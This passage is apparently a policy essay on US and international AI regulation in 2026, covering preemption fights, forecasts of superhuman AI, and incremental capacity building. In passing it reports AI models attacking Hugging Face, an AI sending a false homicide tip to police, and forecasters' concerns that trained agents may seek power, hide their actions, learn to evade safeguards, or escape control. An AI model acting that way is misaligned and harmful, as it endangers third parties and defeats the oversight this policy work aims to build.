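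A federal standard was still a possibility in December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the Democrats' gains in the November elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the patchwork of state laws. If Congress passes only one major AI law in several years, the people who decide what goes into it are choosing between near-term and long-term concerns, even if they think both are important.

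#### State laws for a federal standard

The Obernolte–Trahan draft, called the Great American AI Act, is one example of such a choice. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange for freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Senate proposal would also override state AI laws.

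The plan to preempt state AI laws for three years could weaken both present protections and work on long-term risk, although it looks like a trade of the first for the second. Its freeze on laws about AI development might also stop California from enforcing Senate Bill 53, which concerns catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

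Legislators judging a bargain like this would have to compare the federal rules with the state rules they would replace. Regular audits of four leading developers could be worth more than a weak state law that nobody enforces, but they would be worth much less to a job applicant whose state could no longer act against a discriminatory system. Congress could avoid some of the conflict by overriding only state laws that cover the same subject as the federal law.

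#### Rules for the largest models

Many rules aimed at long-term risk apply only to developers of the most advanced models. This keeps costs down for small companies and lets a regulator concentrate on a few developers. But the rules also leave out most of the software that causes present harm, because a program that ranks job applicants or detects benefit fraud does not have to be large or advanced.

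Likewise, a law on how employers use AI would not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research. Legislators can pass both kinds of rule without conflict. The problem arises if they pass only one and tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models pose a difficulty that more time would not solve. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. For someone worried about catastrophic misuse, this is a good reason to restrict publication.

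Publishing a model is valuable to someone worried about the power of large companies because it lets independent researchers examine the model and lets small firms build products without depending on a few suppliers. Richards and colleagues warned about limits on publication for these two reasons.

Tokson and colleagues list deterring "open-source or other hard-to-regulate forms of AI development" among the benefits of regulating present harms. Many people who care about present harms would consider that a drawback. This weakens the claim that choosing between near-term and long-term concerns is a false choice, because the same rule can help with one concern and hurt the other.

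### A scoring example

The following numbers are invented. A legislature is considering a compulsory discrimination audit, incident reporting, and frontier testing, which means testing the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its advisers give each measure one score from 0 to 10 for near-term benefit and another for long-term benefit. They then combine the two scores using three sets of weights, where 80/20 means near-term benefit counts for 80% of the total.

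| Measure | Near-term benefit | Long-term benefit | Total at 80/20 | Total at 50/50 | Total at 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination audit | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Frontier testing | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

At 80/20, for example, the audit scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. Incident reporting is among the best two measures whatever the weights. If the legislature can pass two measures, members who disagree about priorities can all vote for incident reporting and argue only about the second measure.

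If only one measure can pass, the best choice depends on how much weight a person gives each concern. With *w* as the weight on near-term benefit, the audit scores 1 + 8*w* and frontier testing scores 9 − 8*w*. The audit beats incident reporting when *w* is above 62.5%, and frontier testing beats it when *w* is below 37.5%. Incident reporting scores highest only between those values, for people who weight the two concerns fairly equally. Anyone else who accepted it as a compromise would be giving up a measure they value more.

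The compromise must also serve both concerns reasonably well. If incident reporting scored only 4 for each benefit, it would rank last when the concerns are weighted 50/50, behind two measures that each serve one concern well. This example illustrates Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements.

Suppose someone proposes a limit on publishing model weights, with a near-term score of −4 and a long-term score of 8. Its total is −1.6 at 80/20, 2.0 at 50/50 and 5.6 at 20/80. A member who uses the 80/20 weighting would reject it even if the legislature had unlimited time, because by that weighting it would do more harm than good. More money, staff and hearing time would let the legislature pass all three original measures but would not settle this dispute.

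### Is the risk still long-term?

The two kinds of benefit are easy to tell apart in the scoring example. But the labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become harder to apply because several well-known forecasters now expect the "long-term" danger within a few years.

When Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The estimates are his personal judgement, and he said they did not come from a precise model.

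Christiano's reasoning starts with AI that can do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thinks that within six months this might lead to superintelligent systems and more progress in algorithms than in the previous decade. He also points out that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He was very unsure when full automation would come, and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

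By November Christiano was more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

#### The November forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much shorter forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

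Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on the METR report that Anthropic commissioned before its share sale, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Using METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration, they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. They checked the new forecast with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

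The forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the effect would be much smaller.

#### A sceptical reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed position. The most important objection in the reply is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not towards outperforming experts at everything else. AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect, and METR's report has no evidence on how easily AI could overcome this.

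Tadepalli also doubts that AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. The company probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would also have sped up their work. For AI to be the main cause, it would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast. If it did, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

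This is a strong case against treating 2027 as settled but a weaker one for treating the risk as distant, because someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 may still expect it in 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Some sceptics also question the basic mechanism. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes the widespread belief that self-improving AI will suddenly become far more capable.

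#### How good are the forecasters?

Past forecasts give some support to both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

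*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Their forecasts also change considerably. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, thought there was an even chance of AI as capable as top human experts by 2028. By that November he had moved the date to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a government cannot rewrite its laws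 quickly enough to match each revision.

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four questions, and these forecasts mainly change the answers about time. Loss of control would still involve more advanced AI than exists today, and it remains uncertain and extreme. "Long-term" can therefore still name a kind of risk, but it is misleading about when the risk might arrive. It can suggest that there are decades to prepare, which is not what Christiano and the AI Futures Project expect.

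### What shorter forecasts do to the advice to wait

People who advise dealing with present problems first assume there will be time to deal with long-term risks afterwards. Under Christiano's September estimate, 4 of the 15 percentage points of risk fall in the first year. Even a perfect safeguard that took a year to introduce could remove only the other 11. One that took three years would come too late to remove any of the 15, although it might still prevent later disasters.

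The imaginary agency described earlier needed two years to fix present oversight and four to prepare for advanced AI. If dangerous systems arrived in two years, it would be unprepared whichever job it did first. Besides starting sooner, it would need a smaller measure that it could finish in time, such as a rule that developers must report serious incidents and let outside testers in. If the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze began in 2027, it would last until 2030, so states could not respond to much of what these forecasters expect.

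A government can prepare without being confident about 2027. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that Lifland and colleagues are right, it has to weigh the harm of preparing unnecessarily against the harm of being unprepared if they are. Incident reporting and outside testing would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. Emergency powers to halt AI development would do far more harm than these measures if the danger did not appear, so they need stronger evidence.

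Shorter forecasts also make the two concerns compete more. A legislator who used to weight them equally may give long-term risk about 80% of the weight after reading the November forecasts, and in the scoring example frontier testing then replaces incident reporting as the only measure to pass. People who face discrimination now would lose a law that helps them somewhat and get one that helps them very little, because of a danger that may arrive later than forecast, or never. They would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as a guarantee that the new federal law will leave their state's discrimination rules in force.

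## Can the capacity to regulate be built step by step?

A government that thinks dangerous AI may arrive within a few years can hire experts, collect information and pass modest laws before it knows which rules would help, then add stronger laws as it learns. Several governments had taken first steps by late 2026, which provides some evidence of how long each step takes and what it achieves.

### Muddling through

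The classic defence of small steps is *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 essay by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought officials facing a complicated problem could not follow the textbook advice to settle their goals, compare every option and choose the best, because people disagree about goals and cannot foresee most consequences. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and correct it when they see the results. If each change is small, a mistake does limited damage.

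Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied in 1964 that this works only if existing policy is roughly satisfactory and both the problem and the tools for dealing with it change slowly. AI fits these conditions badly. Its capabilities change within months, and until recently governments had almost no policy on the most advanced models, so there was little to adjust.

Caleb Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), thinks small steps will matter most. His *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous technology. Von Neumann rejected grand solutions such as abolishing war, and expected safety to come from many modest measures that nobody could plan in advance. Over the following decades, governments agreed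 to ban atmospheric nuclear tests, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Watney gives an example of how quickly technical advice on AI can change. Two or three years ago, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted from them. Many now want developers to leave it out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. If a law had required developers to include it, that law might now be making models more dangerous.

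### Radical optionality

The fullest version of the incremental view for AI is Winter and Bullock's essay of April 2026. They call their strategy "radical optionality", meaning that governments should keep as many good options open as they can. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, could really arrive within ten years.
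2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption matters most to anyone who advises delay. If a government could recruit and train a capable agency in a month, it could accept the other three assumptions and still do nothing until the danger was obvious.

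Most of the measures in the essay would give governments information. Companies would publish documents about their safety practices and send more sensitive material, such as detailed test results, to a secure government office. Employees could report serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Independent auditors would later check whether companies' policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Governments would also test models themselves, share findings with allies, help developers protect model weights from theft, and hire more experts than their current work requires, as a reserve for emergencies.

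Some of these measures would require little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Such small steps can also be easy to reverse. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock would hold off on bans on AI research and on licences that require a company to prove its system safe. Where rules are necessary, they prefer ones that let companies choose how to meet them. They also favour "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require government testing before release, but only once some model can demonstrably break into well-defended computer networks.

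They therefore accept part of the premature-regulation argument, but treat governments' inexperience as a reason to gain experience. They also draw the opposite lesson from the troubles of AI company boards, arguing that the public needs capable institutions of its own because attempts to protect it through clever corporate structures have "so far failed spectacularly".

Winter and Bullock's view of spending is harder to accept. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open, and argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure many times over. This reasoning would justify almost any plausible measure, so it does not help an official choose between two of them. Money also cannot buy everything a government needs. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that companies can pay experts orders of magnitude more than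 governments do, so a few hundred experts may matter more than the size of a budget.

### What an early start is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A government needs three years to build a testing agency, which costs 2 units a year from the day work begins. In each of ten years, there is a 10% chance that a need for the agency arises, if it has not arisen already. An "unprepared year" is one in which the need exists but the agency is not ready.

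| When the need arises | Chance | Unprepared years if work starts now | Unprepared years if work starts when the need arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 9.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 8.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Years 4 to 10 | 38.0% | 0 | 3 |
| Not within ten years | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |

If the government starts now, the expected number of unprepared years is 0.1 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.081 × 1, or about 0.56. If it waits, the expected number is about 1.95, because there is a 65.1% chance that the need arises and the government then always spends three years catching up. Starting now therefore avoids about 1.39 expected unprepared years.

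Over ten years, the early start costs 20. A government that waits must pay for an agency once the need arises, which costs it about 8 on average by the end of year ten. Starting now therefore costs about 12 more than waiting, and it is worthwhile if an unprepared year costs more than about 8. If the government that waits spent nothing, that threshold would be 20 ÷ 1.39, or about 14.

The case for starting early depends heavily on how long it takes to build an agency. The threshold is about 36 if building takes one year and about 10 if it takes five, using the simpler calculation, which ignores later spending by the government that waits.

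The agency might also impose unnecessary rules. If these cost companies another 2 units a year, starting early would cost 40 units and the threshold would double to about 29. Starting early would still be right if the danger were bad enough.

If the need arises in year one, both plans leave the government unprepared for three years. Starting early helps only if there is some time to prepare before the danger arrives.

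### Aviation and cybersecurity

American aviation shows how small steps can add up to a strong regulator. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Commerce Department began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The industry had asked for federal rules because crashes were scaring away passengers and investors. In 1938 Congress moved the work to a specialised authority. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 it made the accident investigators independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

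This took almost fifty years, and regulators learned much of what they knew from fatal crashes. Investigators could usually work out the cause of a crash from the wreckage, and even a terrible crash killed hundreds of people rather than millions. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no comparable evidence to study, and the death toll might be far higher.

Aviation regulation also differs from Winter and Bullock's plan because the government had binding powers from the beginning. Commercial pilots who flew between states needed a licence in the 1920s, long before anyone knew what rules jet airliners would require. This history supports gradual regulation, but it supports a first stage with hardly any restrictions less strongly.

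In cybersecurity, small steps mostly did not lead to enforcement. After a bill with security standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate in 2012, President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework with the industry. The framework, published in 2014, gave companies a common way to describe their defences, but nobody inspected the companies that ignored it. Experts came to regard the voluntary approach as a failure, as Lostri and colleagues noted in their comparison of AI with cybersecurity.

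The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could set binding security rules for pipelines but relied on voluntary guidelines. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the staff of the TSA's pipeline security branch had fallen from 14 in 2013 to one in 2014. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, for several days, and the TSA issued mandatory rules within weeks.

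The pipeline rules came from a crisis, after years in which voluntary guidelines had led to nothing stronger. The agency had legal power but almost no staff, and a law that gives an AI regulator only one of these could leave it equally weak. Legislators who want a first step to lead to a second can provide for the second in advance by setting a review date or using an if-then commitment.

### What governments and companies had built by late 2026

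The main measures add different things to a government's capacity:

| Measure | Staff | Information | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | An existing office receives reports | Published safety frameworks and confidential incident reports | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office and an enforcement unit | Registration, incident reports and quarterly risk assessments | Rulemaking and fines |
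| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European AI Office | Safety frameworks and reports on particular models | Fines and orders to restrict a model |
| UK and US testing institutes | Specialist testers | Results of their own tests | None of their own |
| US pre-release access framework | Uses existing agencies | Early access to new models | Voluntary, though officials can use export controls |
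| Planned industry standards body | Private staff | Standards for tests and incident reports | None |

#### California

Senate Bill 53 mainly requires AI developers to disclose information. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards for what they disclose. They must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, they must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though parts may be removed.

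The idea behind the law is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an approach in which developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. This gives the state evidence for later laws.

So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Governor Gavin Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

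Another gap appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and the law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Reporting rules need to cover near misses like this one. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both the law and SB 1047, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake.

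In September 2026 Newsom responded with an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order required state agencies to consider compulsory independent verification, auditors who work inside companies, emergency shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). It also required them to speed up two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. One creates a voluntary scheme of government-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

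California published its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials noticed a failure and began to correct it within months, as Lindblom would have hoped. But recommendations do not bind any company until the state turns them into law.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act gives the state staff and legal power as well as information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act lets a new office inside the state's financial regulator make rules, so officials can fill some gaps without new legislation.

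Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also register and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). New York's AI oversight office will publish annual reports on the safety of advanced models and recommend changes to the law.

The office made its first full-time hire, a technology lawyer named Marc Gilman, in September, just over three months before enforcement was due to begin. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit and chose its leader, but was still hiring staff. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers pay for the state's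 oversight through compulsory fees.

Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could securely exchange confidential AI safety reports through the platform that financial regulators already use. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can handle very sensitive technical information, and want the federal government to collect it. A shared platform would solve only part of this problem, because each state would still need people who could understand the reports.

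#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act phases in its obligations over several years. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

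The code is more demanding than the American state laws. Winter and Bullock explain that a company writes a detailed safety and security framework, then a report on how each model complies with it. In some cases it must send these documents to the European AI Office, which can therefore see material that a company would not want to publish. The office also had a year to learn before it could fine anyone. But Winter and Bullock report that it struggles to recruit, partly because of slow hiring and political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

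#### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ people who can test advanced models. Neither has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. They depend on developers' cooperation, which gives developers some influence over what the testers see.

The institutes differ greatly in funding. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, while in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American one. Winter and Bullock put British funding at roughly ten times the American level. Watney estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI plan, and blames the shortfall mainly on inertia and a lack of political interest. Congress could make up the shortfall without agreeing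 on any restrictions on AI.

Some of the expertise already exists elsewhere in government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also lists other measures that agencies could take with their existing powers and resources, such as advising companies on security and planning for emergencies. But better protection against the theft of models by foreign states would take years, so work on it needs to start early.

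#### Federal access and export controls

The US federal government has also used legal power over AI developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, that would let officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that developers now face a licensing system in practice.

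The export-control action shows that a government can stop a model quickly without a new AI law, but not that officials could judge the danger well. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the access framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what result would lead them to intervene. Early access gives the government valuable information only if it has enough testers to use the 30 days.

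#### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own regulator. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

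The new body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how it would enforce them. FINRA can rely on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the AI body would have no similar backing.

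Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's story, says a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Members of the working group disagree about whether the proposed AI safety organization should test models itself. Some think it should because they doubt CAISI has the resources.

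A private body can hire faster and pay more than a government. It could train auditors and develop tests that a public regulator later adopted. But it cannot force a company to join, or to stay when a standard becomes expensive. Two proposals for private AI regulators, one by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the other by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, address this by having a competent public office license those regulators. That office would need much of the capacity that governments now lack.

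### Could officials misuse their powers?

Winter and Bullock recognise that a government with the capacity to regulate may start finding reasons to use it. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise officials will not abuse new powers. Winter and Bullock rely mainly on legislators to supervise the agencies, and deliberately leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan.

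Events in 2026 suggest that the danger goes beyond excessive caution, because an administration that wants faster progress could use threats and investigations to punish a company for being careful. Austin recounts that Trump threatened leading AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development. Later that month the companies' leaders signed a White House agreement to regulate themselves, which the administration called "morally binding". The next morning the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revealed that the agency was investigating several of the companies.

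A step-by-step approach could also turn a voluntary arrangement into a compulsory one without a clear rule. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House then announced that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional", only weeks after Trump had endorsed self-regulation.

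These cases count against giving officials broad discretion, but they are a poor argument against building the government's expertise. The Commerce Department used export controls and the FTC used its existing powers of investigation, both of which the government would have had even if nobody had proposed an AI testing agency. Clear statutory rules about when officials may act, and a duty to publish their reasons, would protect companies better than keeping the government ignorant.

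Independent expertise may also be harder to maintain than Winter and Bullock hoped. A reader of Bullock's essay pointed to a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, Trump v. Slaughter, which lets the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Experts may hesitate to join an agency whose leaders and purpose could change after each election. An agency that reports its findings to Congress as well as the president would be somewhat less exposed to such changes.

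### Could the industry take over the process?

A regulator that depends on companies for knowledge may come to see problems the way those companies do. Despite its success, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

AI expertise is scarce, so the same people move between companies, governments and research groups. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Li reports that the candidates to advise the industry standards body include Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation director who also advises CAISI, though the companies had not approached everyone on the list. These moves make it harder for a government to get advice from people with no connection to the companies it regulates, though none of them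 proves misconduct.

The industry body could also protect its founders from competition. According to Li, some people in the industry fear that its standards will become a barrier for other developers, especially those that publish their models' weights. Meta and many of these developers would probably not face evaluation at first, but standards written by their rivals could apply to them later.

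Delaying regulation would not reduce the companies' influence, because a government without its own experts has to ask them what their models can do. New York's compulsory fees give its regulator money that a displeased company cannot withhold, but they do not stop staff from hoping for a job in the industry. Public reports and several competing testing organisations would make it easier to notice if a regulator had become too friendly with the companies.

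### Can governments undo their early choices?

Regulations often outlast the conditions that produced them. The 1938 aviation law let the government control airlines' fares and routes as well as oversee safety, and Congress did not seriously begin to remove the controls on fares and routes until 1978.

For AI, Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would not have covered such models, though it would probably still have covered the largest American developers, including OpenAI.

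The EU AI Act has a similar problem. Officials can update parts of its definition of a high-risk general-purpose model, but the Act itself requires them to regulate models rather than the companies that build them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own obligations.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a rule faster than a legislature can pass a bill. This would reduce democratic control over an important decision. Legislators could limit that loss by setting the law's purpose themselves and keeping the power to overrule the agency. They would also need to watch the practical choices officials make when a law is new. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California's early decisions about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will shape its approach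 for years.

A decision to prevent regulation can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to lift a freeze or replace the missing state rules soon, because it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Someone who worries about early commitments has reason to oppose a long freeze as well as a rigid rule.

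### Are the steps too slow?

In the invented example, the government faced a 10% chance each year that it would need its agency. At 30%, starting now would leave about 1.5 expected unprepared years instead of 0.56, and waiting would leave about 2.9. An early start would still save about 1.4 years, roughly as much as before, but the government would probably need the agency before it was ready. If the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right, the case for starting now is therefore stronger, but gradual preparation is less likely to be enough.

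California's timetable shows the difficulty. Moses explains that a new state law normally takes effect the following January. If legislators pass the new safety measures in 2027, developers may not have to follow them until January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. A two-thirds vote could make them take effect sooner. Newsom can also issue executive orders, but many of the measures under discussion probably need legislation.

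Winter and Bullock accept that a government may have to impose real restrictions if grave dangers begin to appear. They leave that judgment to elected officials, who may disagree about whether such dangers have begun to appear. Some people will be convinced when an AI system breaks into another company's computers, while others won't be until someone dies. A government that preserves its options while waiting for better evidence could wait until none of them would work. An if-then commitment reduces this risk, because legislators agree on the trigger before anyone knows which company it will affect. Someone still has to detect that a model has met the trigger, so the commitment needs testers with access to models that companies use only internally.

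Watney proposes preparing for sudden changes in what is politically possible. American legislation often comes in bursts. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA, a military research agency and a large education programme. Watney expects AI to produce at least one such moment, perhaps after a major cyberattack. Legislators will then have little time to work out definitions, budgets or limits on officials' powers, so Watney wants experts to draft and test those details beforehand. Watney warns that without this work, Congress may choose from panicked proposals and rules the industry has written for itself.
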